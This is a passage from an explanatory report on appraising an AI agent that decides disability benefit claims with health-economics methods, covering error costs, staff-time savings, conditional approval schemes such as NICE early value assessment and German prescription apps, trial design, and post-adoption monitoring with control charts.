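This precision is partly false, because nobody has measured the half point. Surveying applicants before and after they receive a decision would help, but people refused a benefit are often already ill or in debt, so the effect of the refusal would be hard to isolate. Life satisfaction scores may also fail to reflect what people resent most about a wrongful refusal, which is being treated unjustly.

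NICE can, at least in principle, base its threshold on what new spending would displace, because the NHS has a fixed budget and measures health gains in one unit. The benefits agency doesn't fully meet either condition. British governments generally fix a department's running costs in advance but let benefit payments rise and fall with the number of people who qualify, so an extra pound of wrongful awards displaces nothing in particular. A pound saved on caseworkers may return to the Treasury and pay for road repairs, whose value nobody can measure in correct benefit decisions. The £1,500 is therefore only an opinion about what a correct decision is worth, however carefully somebody arrived at it.

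The agency can recover part of the anchor if it keeps the savings. If second readings of difficult claims prevented one wrong decision for every £900 spent, the £4 million a year that the agent saves would prevent about 4,400 wrong decisions, twice as many as the agent adds. At £2,500 each, the money would prevent only 1,600, and the agency would make more wrong decisions than before. This is close to the test that Vallejo-Torres and colleagues want NICE to use, and the agency could run it without asking anyone what a correct decision is worth.

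### The agency's calculation

If a wrong decision is valued at £1,500, the agent's 0.011 extra errors per claim cost £16.50. Subtracting this from the £20 saving leaves a net benefit of £3.50 a claim, or £700,000 a year. The agent would produce a net loss if a wrong decision were valued at more than about £1,818.

| Assumption changed | Net benefit per claim | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
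| None | £3.50 | £0.7m |
| The agent adds 0.5 points of error | £12.50 | £2.5m |
| The agent adds 2.5 points of error | −£17.50 | −£3.5m |
| A wrong decision costs £1,000 | £9.00 | £1.8m |
| A wrong decision costs £2,000 | −£2.00 | −£0.4m |
| A tenth of the caseworkers' freed time goes unused | −£2.50 | −£0.5m |
| Integration costs £2 million, spread over five years | £1.50 | £0.3m |

The analysts think the smaller increase in errors is more likely, so the agent would probably be a good buy but might be a very bad one. The £3.50 figure is the average of those two outcomes and isn't close to either.

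The agent's net benefit also depends on the value given to a WELLBY. It is about £6.70 a claim at the bottom of the Treasury's range and about 30p at the top. Adjusting the top WELLBY value for inflation since 2019 would make the net benefit negative.

### Costs that business cases leave out

A vendor's quote covers the software, but Hill and colleagues list other costs to the health service: monitoring performance, auditing outputs, responding to incidents, checking updates, managing cybersecurity and retraining staff. These costs recur, and they usually grow as more sites adopt the product. HTA analysts include years of follow-up appointments in the cost of implants, and Hill and colleagues want NICE to treat the upkeep of AI in the same way. They also want NICE to include the work of buying the product and connecting it to existing systems, which varies greatly between sites.

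The £30 per claim that the agency spends on assurance and human checks covers most of this upkeep, but not integration. Connecting the agent to an old records system for £2 million would use up nearly three years of net benefit, and the agency might well have switched to a different agent by then.

Published studies often don't give enough detail for a reader to find such omissions. NICE reviewed economic evaluations of AI in health care and found poor input data, conflicts of interest and unclear accounts of what the AI did. It then developed CHEERS-AI, a reporting checklist that keeps the 28 items of an existing standard for economic evaluations, adds AI-related detail in eight places and introduces ten new items. The new items include user autonomy and whether the AI learns over time. A study can report every item and still depend on a bad assumption, but readers could at least see the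 assumption. The benefits agency could ask its vendor to complete the checklist, with applicants in place of patients.

The largest omission in an appraisal is often the effect on staff time. In July 2026, NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times* set out plans to spend £10 billion over three years on technology, including AI that directs patients to the right service and AI that takes notes during appointments. It projected £41 billion in benefits over a decade. *AI might help the NHS*, an article in the BMJ, responded that spending on this scale should be transparent and based on evidence. It contrasted the programme with new medicines, which are assessed by regulators and NICE and are expected to go through randomised trials before widespread use.

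The NHS published a breakdown in August, by which time the projection had risen to £43 billion. According to *Estimated impact of the £10 bn investment in NHS's technology* (2026), every investment has a full business case that follows the Green Book, and the planners scaled down each benefit to reflect their confidence in it. They also acknowledged that the evidence is weaker for AI triage and notetaking. This approach is more careful than the press release suggested, but the business cases are internal, so no outside group can test them as an external assessment group would test a drug company's model. The King's Fund, a health think tank, welcomed the plan to measure benefits as the programme proceeds, but said that evidence on the size of the productivity gains is still limited.

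Over a third of the projected benefit, £15.3 billion, comes from a programme called Frontline Productivity, and most of that is saved staff time. The NHS values each hour saved at the cost of employing someone for an hour. It classes all of the programme's productivity savings as "non-cash releasing", meaning that they free capacity without reducing spending. A reader who compares the £43 billion of benefits with the £10 billion of spending might therefore overestimate how much money the NHS will save.

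York Health Economics Consortium's *Does saving healthcare professionals' time really save money?* gives an example of a technology that costs £25,000 a year and frees 1,500 hours of nursing time. At £50 an hour, that time is worth £75,000, so the technology appears to save £50,000 a year. If nurses can use none of the time, it loses £25,000 a year, and it breaks even if they use about a third of the time. The Consortium adds that saving each nurse two minutes a day rarely lets anyone see another patient, though it may still improve the nurse's day.

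The margin is much smaller for the benefits agency. The agent frees £60 of caseworkers' time on each claim, but its net benefit is only £3.50, so the benefit disappears if about 6% of the freed time goes unused, which is the work of 23 of the agency's 400 caseworkers. The agency would have to move staff to other useful work, such as checking the agent's decisions, or let them go. Redundancy payments would reduce the first year's savings.

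Managers may also promise the same saved hour twice, once as a cut in spending and once as time for other work. *Budget 2026* (Pye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the chancellor announced a review of NHS productivity and AI "so staff can spend time with patients, not admin". The review is part of a wider effort to reduce government spending. An extra hour that a nurse spends with a patient may be valuable, but it does not reduce spending. An appraiser should ask the agency to state in advance how many posts it will cut and how many hours it will move to other work.

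Induced demand is the extra use of a service that results when it becomes easier to use or better at finding cases. Hill and colleagues give the example of AI that detects more disease and so leads to more tests, referrals and years of monitoring. The government's impact statement, reproduced in techUK's *Government 10 Year Health Plan impact statement*, warns that new technology can raise total spending by meeting previously unmet demand.

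If the agent made applying easier and claims rose by 5% as a result, the agency would handle 10,000 more claims, at a cost of £400,000. Some of the new applicants would have always qualified but never claimed. Paying them would strain the benefits budget, but reaching them would also be the agent's best result, and an appraisal that recorded only the cost would count it as a loss. Extra appeals are more clearly a loss, and they may be paid for by a tribunal with a separate budget, in which case the agency's own accounts would not include them.

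### What falling AI prices change

Vendors will argue that an agent that barely pays for itself today will be a bargain next year. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

If the agent's own price fell 13-fold, from £10 a claim to 77p, its net benefit would rise from £3.50 a claim to about £12.70. But the agency would still pay £30 a claim for assurance and human checks, so the total cost would fall by less than a quarter, from £40 to about £31. A second 13-fold fall would add only about 70p to the net benefit. If the agent turned out to add 2.5 points of error, it would still lose the agency more than £8 a claim.

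The agency may not benefit from the whole fall in price either. Epoch AI's estimate holds performance constant, but vendors tend to move customers to newer and better models. They also charge through subscriptions, licences or fees per use, which may not follow the cost of running the model. Managers may also use a cheaper agent for more tasks, which raises the total bill. Hill and colleagues do not ask NICE to model expected price changes. That seems right for this agent at least, because its price matters much less than its error rate.

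Managers who want larger savings will look next at the £30. Cutting it by £10 would raise the net benefit by £10 a claim if nothing else changed, but the net benefit would fall if errors rose by more than about 0.7 percentage points (£10 / £1,500).

Cheap models could be more useful if the agency spent the saving on accuracy. It could run every claim through two different agents and send their disagreements to a caseworker. Reducing the extra errors from 1.1 points to 0.5 would be worth £9 a claim, about as much as the entire 13-fold fall in price. The two agents may make the same mistakes, so the agency would have to test whether they do.

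### Who gains and who loses

Net benefit is a total of gains and losses that can fall on different people. Taxpayers receive the £20. Most applicants notice little, and some may get an answer sooner. The losses fall on the extra people whom the agency wrongly refuses, and on those it later asks to repay money they have spent.

*AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) describes a pilot to reduce wasteful procedures in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old with a painful back condition, was refused an injection three times, and learned at the third refusal that an AI system had made the decision. His case shows that an average saving means little to a patient who is still in pain, but we can't tell from one case how often the system is wrong.

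Errors may also be concentrated in one group. Suppose that people applying in a second language make 10% of claims and suffer half of the agent's extra errors. Their error rate rises by 5.5 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for everyone else. At £1,500 a mistake, using the agent produces a net loss of £62.50 on each of their claims and a net gain of about £10.80 on each of the others. Keeping second-language claims with caseworkers would be fairer and would raise the agency's net benefit from £700,000 to about £1.95 million a year, but the agency would discover this only if it measured errors separately for each group. Hill and colleagues recommend such subgroup analysis where the evidence is credible, and list language among the characteristics to examine.

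Fairness and efficiency will sometimes conflict. A group might suffer slightly more errors even though the agent saves money on its claims. The agency could then give more weight to mistakes that hurt people with the least money to fall back on. There is a partial precedent at NICE, which can accept a higher price for a treatment when a disease involves significant health inequalities, as it did with a gene therapy for sickle cell disease.

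It is harder to settle whether savings can justify any extra errors. HTA accepts that when NICE recommends an expensive drug, other patients, whom nobody can identify, go without care. The agency's caseworkers already make mistakes, and a rule against any increase in errors would block every cheaper process that made more of them, even one that freed money to help far more people.

But the comparison with the NHS is weaker than it looks, because a patient usually has no right to a treatment that NICE has rejected, whereas an applicant who meets the conditions for a disability benefit is legally entitled to it. An agency that wrongly refuses a claim still owes the applicant the money, however much it has saved on other claims. It can reasonably accept a higher error rate only if it finds and corrects the mistakes quickly, without relying on sick people to appeal.

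Part of the saving could pay for a caseworker to review each refusal before the letter goes out. If the agency refuses 80,000 claims a year and each review takes 30 minutes, the reviews would cost £800,000 a year, or £4 of the £20 saved on each claim. If each wrongful refusal costs £2,500, the reviews would pay for themselves once they prevented 320 wrongful refusals a year.

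## Recommending use while evidence is still being gathered

The agency's expected net benefit of £3.50 a claim is the average of a 70% chance of gaining £12.50 and a 30% chance of losing £17.50. A committee that could only approve or reject the agent would have to approve it, because the average is positive, and accept a 30% chance of losing £3.5 million a year. HTA bodies created intermediate decisions for cases like this.

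*A Comprehensive Algorithm for Approval of Health Technologies* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2016) sets out seven questions that lead a payer to one of four decisions. The payer can approve a technology outright, approve it while researchers collect more evidence, allow it only inside a study, or reject it.

| Question | The benefits agency's answer |
|---|---|
| Is the technology expected to be cost-effective? | Yes, by £3.50 a claim |
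| Would adoption involve large costs that nobody could recover? | Yes: connecting the records system, and losing experienced caseworkers |
| Does more research seem worthwhile? | Yes, because there is a 30% chance that adoption is a mistake |
| Is the research possible after approval, or without it? | After approval, only if some claims stay with caseworkers |
| Will other uncertainties resolve with time? | Partly, as new versions and prices appear |
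| Is the research worth more than it costs? | It depends on how long the answer stays true |
| Is early approval worth more than it puts at risk? | It depends on the cost of reversing it |

A favourable answer to the first question is not enough for outright approval. Claxton and colleagues show that a payer may be right to restrict a cost-effective technology to research, or even reject it for now, if approval would commit money it could never recover. A payer may also be right to approve a product it expects to lose money on, while research is carried out alongside. This applies when only routine use can produce the evidence, as with very rare harms, and the evidence is worth more than the expected loss.

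### What the missing evidence is worth

Value of information is the expected gain from reducing uncertainty before deciding. The simplest version assumes perfect information, meaning that research would remove all the uncertainty. The benefits agency would then adopt the agent in the good case and refuse it in the bad one, for an expected benefit of 0.7 × £12.50 + 0.3 × £0 = £8.75 a claim. Without the research, the expected benefit is £3.50 a claim. Perfect information is worth the difference, which is £5.25 a claim, or £1.05 million a year. Multiplying the chance of a mistake by its cost gives the same answer (0.3 × £17.50).

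Any real study would be worth less than this, because it would leave some doubt. Suppose the agency ran a trial with 2,800 claims in each group. Sampling error would lead it to drop a good agent about 6% of the time and to keep a bad one about 13% of the time. Allowing for these errors, the expected benefit would be about £7.50 a claim, so the trial would be worth about £4 a claim, or £0.8 million a year. Having senior staff re-decide all 5,600 claims would cost about £340,000.

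The earlier design, with 27,200 claims, would cost £1.6 million, more than a year of perfect information is worth. The agency mainly needs to know whether the increase is 0.5 or 2.5 points, and a much smaller trial can usually distinguish between the two.

*Decision uncertainty and value of further research* applied the same reasoning to a way of repairing complex aneurysms in the main abdominal artery. Few patients could benefit, so perfect information was worth only about £11 million in total, too little to justify a long, expensive trial. But most of the uncertainty concerned deaths from the operation itself, so a randomised trial with short follow-up, or even a good observational study, might be enough. The analysis favoured using the repair only in research.

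For an AI agent, the value of research also depends on how quickly the product changes. If the agency's answer stayed true for only five weeks, as it might for the interviewing agent discussed earlier, perfect information would be worth about £100,000, and even the small trial would not pay for itself. The result would have to remain useful for about five months to justify the trial's cost. The agency should therefore pay for the trial only if it can apply the result to later versions, for example by rerunning the trial claims on each update.

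A discount does not remove the need for evidence. Claxton and colleagues point out that if a product may do harm, it can be right to reject it or restrict it to research even when it is free. If the vendor gave the agent away, the agency would still lose £7.50 a claim in the bad case, and perfect information would still be worth £450,000 a year.

### Adopting first or trying first

The agency could learn about the agent by using it for all claims and monitoring the results, or by using it for only 10% of claims. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that a year of either approach would resolve the uncertainty, that the research would cost the same either way, and that the agency could stop using the agent at no cost.

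| Decision | Expected benefit, first year | Expected benefit, each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere, collect no evidence | £0.70m | £0.70m |
| Adopt everywhere while learning | £0.70m | £1.75m |
| Try the agent on 10% of claims | £0.07m | £1.75m |
| Reject | £0 | £0 |

Learning raises the later benefit to £1.75 million (0.7 × £2.5 million) because the agency keeps the agent only in the good case. On these assumptions, the agency should adopt the agent everywhere at once, since running the trial would lose it £0.63 million in the first year and gain it nothing in return.

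But learning may stop once a product is in general use. *Coverage with evidence development, only in research, risk sharing or patient access* (Walker, Sculpher and colleagues, 2012) explains that manufacturers then have less reason to pay for research, doctors may think a trial unethical, and patients who can already get the treatment may not want to join one. The agency would have similar trouble, because once the agent handled every claim, there would be no caseworkers' decisions to compare it with, and managers would already have spent the savings. If adoption did end the research, the agency would keep getting the result in the first row of the table. The trial would overtake that result about seven months into the second year, and be £1.05 million a year better after that.

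Dropping the agent would also cost money. Suppose the agency had let 300 caseworkers go, and that recruiting and training each replacement cost £10,000. Reversal would cost £3 million, and the 30% chance of it would take £0.9 million off the value of adopting everywhere. The first year would then be worth −£0.20 million, against £0.07 million for the trial. The trial is worth more whenever reversal costs more than £2.1 million. Ending a trial would cost something too, but even if it cost a tenth as much as full reversal, the trial would be worth −£0.02 million, still more than adopting everywhere.

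Faster learning strengthens the case for a trial. If the trial could give an answer in six months, adopting everywhere would earn only about £0.3 million more than the trial in that time, and a reversal cost of little more than £1 million would cancel that advantage.

The agency could also wait. Walker and colleagues imagine a treatment that will either add 1 QALY a year or lose half a QALY a year, with equal chances, for ten years. It needs an initial investment worth 2 QALYs. Adopting it now yields 0.5 QALYs on average (2.5 − 2). If the treatment's effect will become known after a year whatever the payer does, waiting yields 3.5 QALYs on average, because the payer invests only if the treatment is beneficial and then gains 9 QALYs over the remaining nine years (0.5 × (9 − 2)). The difference of 3 QALYs is the option value of delay.

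Waiting helps an agency buying AI less than this suggests, because new versions keep coming and some uncertainty always remains. Health economists call this problem Buxton's law, which states that it is always too early to evaluate a technology properly until, suddenly, it is too late. The trial on 10% of claims looks like the agency's best option. In the bad case, it would cause about 500 extra wrong decisions in a year, compared with 5,000 if the agency adopted the agent everywhere.

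### NICE's early recommendations

In 2022, NICE began to offer its own version of approval with research, for devices and software. Its *Early value assessment interim statement* (2022) describes an assessment, now called early-use assessment, that takes about six months. The committee can make any of the four decisions that Claxton and colleagues set out, except outright approval. It may also consider what reversing the decision would cost, including equipment, training and reorganised services.

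Most NICE evaluations of digital products recommend at least some of the products they assess. In *NICE evaluations of AI and digital technologies*, Harmala, Unwin and colleagues count 236 products in 33 evaluations since 2010, with 28 of the evaluations taking the early route. Of the 27 evaluations that NICE had finished, 23 recommended at least some of the products. Harmala, Unwin and colleagues work for NICE, and counting by topic makes approval look easier than it is, because a topic counts as a success even if only one product in ten is recommended. Wong and McArthur report in *Learning while using* that 11 of 12 early assessments between June 2025 and June 2026 recommended at least one product, but that only 41 of the 89 products were recommended.

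NICE often lacks the most important evidence about these products. Heptinstall, Wakhungu and Adkins reviewed assessments from 2023 to 2025 in *Adoption and Evidence Generation in NICE Early Value Assessments (EVA) for Medtech* and found that 86% lacked evidence on how the product compares with current care in ordinary use, 64% on the cost of putting it into practice and 50% on how usable it is. Harmala and colleagues likewise found that effectiveness was the most common gap that NICE called essential. These gaps are not a problem in themselves, because the early route exists for products with thin evidence, but the policy works only if somebody then does the research.

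Lovell, Barnish and colleagues (2025), in *NICE's early value assessment*, doubt that this will happen reliably. Their group at the University of Exeter has carried out five of these assessments. By May 2025 NICE had published 21 assessments and recommended use while further evidence was gathered in 19. Of the 17 that had evidence plans, 11 allowed three years, three allowed two, one allowed four and two gave no period.

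Companies must tell NICE within six months how they will collect the evidence, then report each year, and NICE may withdraw its guidance if they do not. However, there are no agreed quality standards, and a company that collects poor data faces no clear penalty beyond a greater risk of rejection later. NICE states that an evidence plan is neither a research contract nor a promise that NICE will lead the work. When Lovell and colleagues wrote, one round of public funding had supported seven projects, and no product had reached the end of its evidence period. They expected the first reassessments in 2026.

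Some products drop out before then. Heptinstall and colleagues report changes after the assessment in nearly 40% of cases and withdrawal in 18%. Their totals do not quite add up, and they give no reasons for the withdrawals, so the 18% may include products whose makers went out of business as well as products that failed.

Walker and colleagues identified the weakness ten years before the programme began. They treat approval with research as an option only for a payer that can ensure the research is done, and they judged that NICE had limited power to do so. A benefits agency is better placed because it signs the contract, pays the bills and holds the data, and it can require the study as a condition of sale.

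The Exeter group's other criticisms apply more strongly to agents. NICE does not require a value-of-information analysis, so it may ask for evidence that is not worth the cost of collecting. A quick assessment is also least reliable for borderline products, and companies have an incentive to charge the most that a buyer will accept, which makes their products borderline. NICE tends to reserve the early route for low-risk products, but Lovell and colleagues note that a small risk to very many people can add up to as much harm as a large risk to a few. An agent that handles 200,000 claims a year could cause harm in this way.

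### Germany's prescription apps

Germany has gone further by making insurers pay during the trial period. Since 2020, doctors have been able to prescribe health apps from an official list. An app in a lower risk class can join the list provisionally, before its maker has proved any benefit. The maker then has a year, or two at most, to prove one. If it doesn't, the regulator should remove the app.

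By the end of 2025, the regulator had listed 74 apps, according to GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), the national association of statutory health insurers. Only 14 had proof of benefit when they were first listed. Of the 60 listed provisionally, 34 became permanent, 16 were removed because their makers could not show a benefit, and ten were still provisional.

The industry considers this a success. *DiGA-Report 2025*, which Meskendahl and Bachmann wrote for the app makers' association, puts the success rate at nearly 70% (34 of the 50 apps whose trials had ended). Including the ten apps still on trial lowers it to 57%. Leaving them out is reasonable if their trials started recently, but the insurers say several apps have stayed on trial well past the two-year limit, in some cases because of lawsuits.

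The two sides disagree more deeply about money. Makers set their own price for the first year, and it has averaged €544. The negotiated price averages €227, but it usually takes effect late, because the insurers cannot negotiate until the trial ends. The insurers have therefore advanced €63 million that they are entitled to reclaim, on top of €56 million in non-refundable first-year prices. Some makers have become insolvent and cannot repay what they owe. GKV-Spitzenverband wants negotiated prices from the first day and an end to provisional listing.

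Meskendahl and Bachmann think the same record shows how important the trial phase is. They have a point, because 34 of the 48 permanent apps started provisionally, and without that route patients would have got them later or not at all. But permanent status does not prove a large benefit. The insurers report that one in five of those 34 kept only part of its original scope. In a foreword to the industry's own report, the head of the regulator cites a review which found that the studies vary greatly and that readers should check the reported effects for bias.

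A trial period would have little point if every app passed, so the 16 removals do not show that the scheme failed. The insurers' complaint about price is a much stronger objection. Negotiating prices from the first day would address most of it and keep the provisional route open. If the agency's vendor charged 2.4 times its eventual price during the trial, as German makers have on average, it would charge £24 a claim instead of £10, and the expected gain of £3.50 would become a loss of £10.50.

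### The Cancer Drugs Fund and Medicare

From 2011 to 2016, England's Cancer Drugs Fund spent more than £1 billion on drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed. It had no serious plan for research and produced little usable evidence on whether patients did better. The government relaunched it in 2016, and companies must now agree what data to collect before a drug enters the fund.

Agreements to collect data have not guaranteed good data. Lovell and colleagues cite studies of drugs that NICE recommended conditionally, including those paid for by the fund, which found that companies often failed to comply with requests for data, that some of the data did not address the main uncertainties, and that its quality varied greatly. They fear the same problems will occur with devices and software, even though NICE's evidence plans for those products are generally more detailed.

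Medicare in the United States uses the term "coverage with evidence development" for two different policies. Walker and colleagues explain that one covers only patients in a trial or registry, while the other also covers patients outside such studies but requires doctors to supply extra clinical information. The first is close to use only in research, and the second to approval with research. A vendor that offered a benefits agency "coverage with evidence" could mean either.

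An earlier Medicare decision shows how well the strict version can work. In the 1990s, after surgeons had begun removing damaged lung tissue from people with emphysema, Medicare decided to pay for the operation only within a randomised trial. The National Emphysema Treatment Trial enrolled 1,218 patients. It found that one group was so likely to die after surgery that the researchers stopped enrolling such patients, while another group clearly benefited. The operation is irreversible, so adopting it before the trial could have done serious and permanent harm. Medicare could also ensure that the research happened, because patients had no other way to get the operation paid for.

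### AI products now on trial

NICE's draft guidance on prostate scans, one of its newest conditional recommendations for AI, would let hospitals use five programs for two years, but two others need more research first, according to pharmaphorum's *Five AI tools to spot prostate cancer backed for NHS use* (2026). During those years, the makers must show how accurate the programs are in ordinary use and how they affect biopsy numbers, waiting times, radiologists' workload and patients' outcomes. Prabhakar Rajan, a urologist quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to NICE draft guidance and evidence generation plan*, warned that finding suspicious areas on a scan is different from improving patients' health.

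The guidance was still a draft on 2 December 2026, according to Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026). NICE had planned to publish the draft in August and the final version on 12 November, but it did not publish the draft until 23 October. A ten-week delay matters little for a locked program that reads scans, but an evaluation of an agent may stay useful for only five weeks.

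Digital Health's *NHS AI trial to diagnose prostate cancer up to a month faster* (2025) reported that NHS England was already paying for a pilot of one of the five programs, Prostate Intelligence (Pi), at up to 15 hospitals. NICE has allowed more time for five other programs, which help doctors spot growths in the bowel. They have four years to produce evidence, according to Digital Health's *NICE recommends AI tools that spot bowel cancer warnings earlier*.

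All these programs advise a doctor who makes the decision, but Utah has tested a system closer to the benefits agent. In January 2026 the state announced that Doctronic, the company whose urgent care system was discussed earlier, could use AI to renew some routine prescriptions without a doctor's approval. Under the plan, doctors would first review 250 renewals in each class of medicine, and the system could then issue renewals in that class on its own.

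Supervised release of this kind limits the damage from early mistakes and tests the system on real patients. But 250 renewals without a serious error would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a serious error rate above about one in 80. The system could therefore start issuing prescriptions alone with rarer faults still undiscovered.

### Terms for the agency's trial

The agency's permission should name the study, who will run it and who will pay for it. In this case, the study compares 2,800 of the agent's decisions with 2,800 from caseworkers, has senior staff judge which are wrong, and costs about £340,000. The vendor could reasonably contribute money, but it should not choose the claims or judge the decisions. The agency should not start using the agent until the study is funded, because it will have even less reason to find the money once the savings begin.

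The agency should fix the price before anyone knows whether the agent works. The German insurers' unpaid refunds suggest that it should also hold back part of the fee instead of trying to reclaim it later. If it kept £5 of the £10 fee until the study's results were available, it would hold up to £100,000 after a year's trial on 10% of claims. This would give the vendor a reason to cooperate, but it would not cover the agency's losses if the agent performed badly. The trial could lose £350,000 in a year, while the vendor's entire fee would be only £200,000.

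NICE's usual period of three years is far too long for an agent. At 10% of claims, the agent would decide 2,800 in a little over seven weeks. The permission could expire after six months, which would leave time to mark the decisions and hold a meeting. It should lapse automatically unless the agency renews it. Otherwise, somebody has to argue for withdrawal against managers who like the agent and a vendor who may sue. The blog Healthcare Economist lists the payer's ability to leave the agreement as part of good practice for drug deals that depend on later evidence.

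The agency should agree before the trial which results would make it stop using the agent. If each wrong decision costs £1,500, the agent loses money when it raises the error rate by more than about 1.3 percentage points. The agency initially thought the good case more likely, so after a trial of this size it should drop the agent if the measured increase is above about 1.6 points. It should publish that threshold in advance. Some events, such as sending medical records to the wrong person, should stop the trial without any calculation, and a named official should have the power to switch the agent off that day.

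Finally, the agency needs enough caseworkers to take the work back. This is easy during the trial, because they still decide 90% of claims. It would be much harder if the agency adopted the agent everywhere and kept some caseworkers in reserve. Suppose a reserve cut the cost of reversal from £3 million to £1 million. Adoption would then be worth £0.40 million in the first year, before subtracting the reserve's pay, compared with £0.07 million for the trial. For adoption to be worth at least as much as the trial, the reserve could cost no more than £0.33 million. That would pay for 11 caseworkers, who could hardly rebuild a service that used to employ 400.

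If the trial succeeds and the agency expands the agent's use, the random 5% of claims that it sends to caseworkers for comparison would keep about 20 of them practised at deciding claims without the agent. That is still too few to take over from the agent immediately, but they could train replacements.

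## Monitoring the agent after adoption and withdrawing it

Suppose the trial goes well. The agent gets 8.5% of decisions wrong, half a percentage point more than the caseworkers, and the agency extends it to every office. The trial evidence covers only the version the agency tested, so the agency needs a way to notice when the agent gets worse and to stop using it. Health care has long monitored products in use, but it has much less experience of withdrawing them.

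### How health care watches products in use

For medicines, post-market surveillance starts with spontaneous reports, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a drug has caused harm tells the regulator. Britain set up its reporting system, the Yellow Card scheme, in 1964 after thalidomide caused severe birth defects. A single report proves little, because people who take medicines are often ill anyway. Analysts therefore look for signals, which are patterns that deserve investigation. If 5% of the reports about one drug mention liver damage, compared with 1% of the reports about all other drugs, the ratio is five and the drug should be investigated. Analysts cannot tell from this ratio how common the damage is, because many harms go unreported and the reports do not record how many people took the drug safely.

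A registry can show how often problems occur, because it records everyone who receives a product and what happens to them. In 2010 DePuy recalled its ASR metal hip implant after registry data showed that about one patient in eight had needed another operation within five years.

Device manufacturers must by law report problems, and stronger rules came into force in Great Britain in June 2025, according to MHRA's *Medical devices*. Under MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements*, a manufacturer has two days to report a serious threat to public health, ten days for a death or an unexpected serious decline in someone's health, and 15 days for other serious incidents. Manufacturers must also report near misses, and must meet the deadlines even if some information is missing. They must report a significant rise in the number or severity of incidents, judged against thresholds they set beforehand,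 if it could upset the balance of benefit and risk. They then investigate and take corrective action, which may mean new instructions, a software fix or a recall.

The regulator oversees this work, while NICE decides whether its own recommendation still holds. For AI, Hill and colleagues want NICE to know who monitors a product and what would prompt a review, but not to take over safety oversight. The benefits agency would again have to do both jobs.

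NICE guidance often used to give a review date, but Hill and colleagues report that NICE relatively rarely carried out these reviews and found it hard to prioritise them over other work. Registry evidence was especially difficult, because nobody could tell whether it contained anything new without spending considerable time analysing it. The benefits agency should therefore pay for an analyst as well as set a review date.

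### The record for AI devices

Three studies have matched AI devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with recall records: *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025), *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025), and *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). In the United States, a recall can mean either correcting a product or removing it.

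| Study | Devices | Devices with a recall | Further finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | 40 (5.8%) | Software problems caused 85 of 113 recalls |
| Lee and colleagues | 950 | 60 (6.3%) | 43% of 182 recalls came within a year of clearance |
| Ren and colleagues | 903 | 43 (4.8%) | The median time to recall was 458 days |

The studies cover many of the same devices, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. A low recall rate may also mean that faults went unnoticed or that companies fixed them without announcing it. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls. They also found that 108 of the 182 recalls were still unresolved when the study ended, including 20 that had been open for more than three years.

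Devices with weaker evidence were recalled more often. Ren and colleagues found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study were recalled, compared with 2.6% of devices with one, though the link was much less certain after they adjusted for other differences. Lee and colleagues found that devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall.

Companies often recalled devices that had drawn no public warning. Of the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' study, 22 had no matching report in the FDA's database of adverse events and no matching safety notice in 18 European countries. Among the recalled devices that did have reports, the most common problem was how people used them, which affected 12 devices. The agency should therefore watch how caseworkers use the agent as well as what it produces.

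The reports are often poor. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from the same FDA database. None gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date, and 73% did not say whether a health professional had made the report, compared with 43% for devices in general. Two reports recorded deaths, but neither indicated that the device was to blame. The paper says that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, although its own breakdown puts the four largest product types at 82%. On either figure, a few products account for most of the reports, and nobody can tell whether they are the worst devices, the most widely used or those with the most conscientious makers.

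Some AI failures are visible only across many cases, so better forms would not reveal them. Babic and colleagues imagine a program that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease that only 30 of them have. The program is clearly wrong, but no single prediction looks like a malfunction. Similarly, an applicant whom the agent wrongly refuses cannot know whether it made an isolated mistake or has begun to misread every report from one hospital, so the agency would have to count errors itself.

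### A control chart for the agency

A control chart plots a measure over time and raises an alarm when the measure moves further than chance normally would. The agency expects 8.5% of decisions to be wrong. If reviewers check n decisions in a week, the standard error of the measured rate is

SE = √[0.085 × (1 − 0.085) / n]

The alarm line is commonly set three standard errors above the expected rate. The agent decides about 3,800 claims a week, and the agency could check all of them or a random tenth.

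| | Check every claim | Check a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per week | 3,800 | 380 |
| Standard error | 0.45 points | 1.43 points |
| Alarm line | 9.9% | 12.8% |
| Chance of an alarm each week if the true rate is 10.5% | 90% | 7% |
| Average wait for an alarm | About 1 week | About 14 weeks |

An error rate of 10.5%, the bad case the agency feared before the trial, means 76 more wrong decisions a week than expected, or more than 1,000 during the 14-week wait. Lowering the alarm line to two standard errors would catch the rise in about 29% of weeks, but it would also cause a false alarm nearly every year.

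A 30-minute check costs £10 in caseworkers' time, so checking every claim would cost £9 more per claim than checking a tenth of them. The extra cost would use up most of the £12.50 per claim that the agency gains from a good version of the agent, although correcting mistakes before letters go out would recover some of the money.

A cumulative sum chart is a cheaper improvement that also uses results from earlier weeks. Each week, the analyst calculates how many standard errors the measured rate is above the expected rate, subtracts 0.5 and adds the result to a running total. The total resets to zero whenever it turns negative and triggers an alarm when it reaches 5. With 380 checks, a rise to 10.5% is a gap of 1.4 standard errors, so the total grows by about 0.9 a week and reaches 5 in about six weeks. False alarms are about as rare as with the three-standard-error line.

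Small groups need extra checks. If a tenth of applicants apply in a second language, a random sample of 380 will include only about 38 of them, and the three-standard-error line for that group is at 22%. The agency could check a larger share of their claims and adjust for the extra sampling when it calculates the overall rate.

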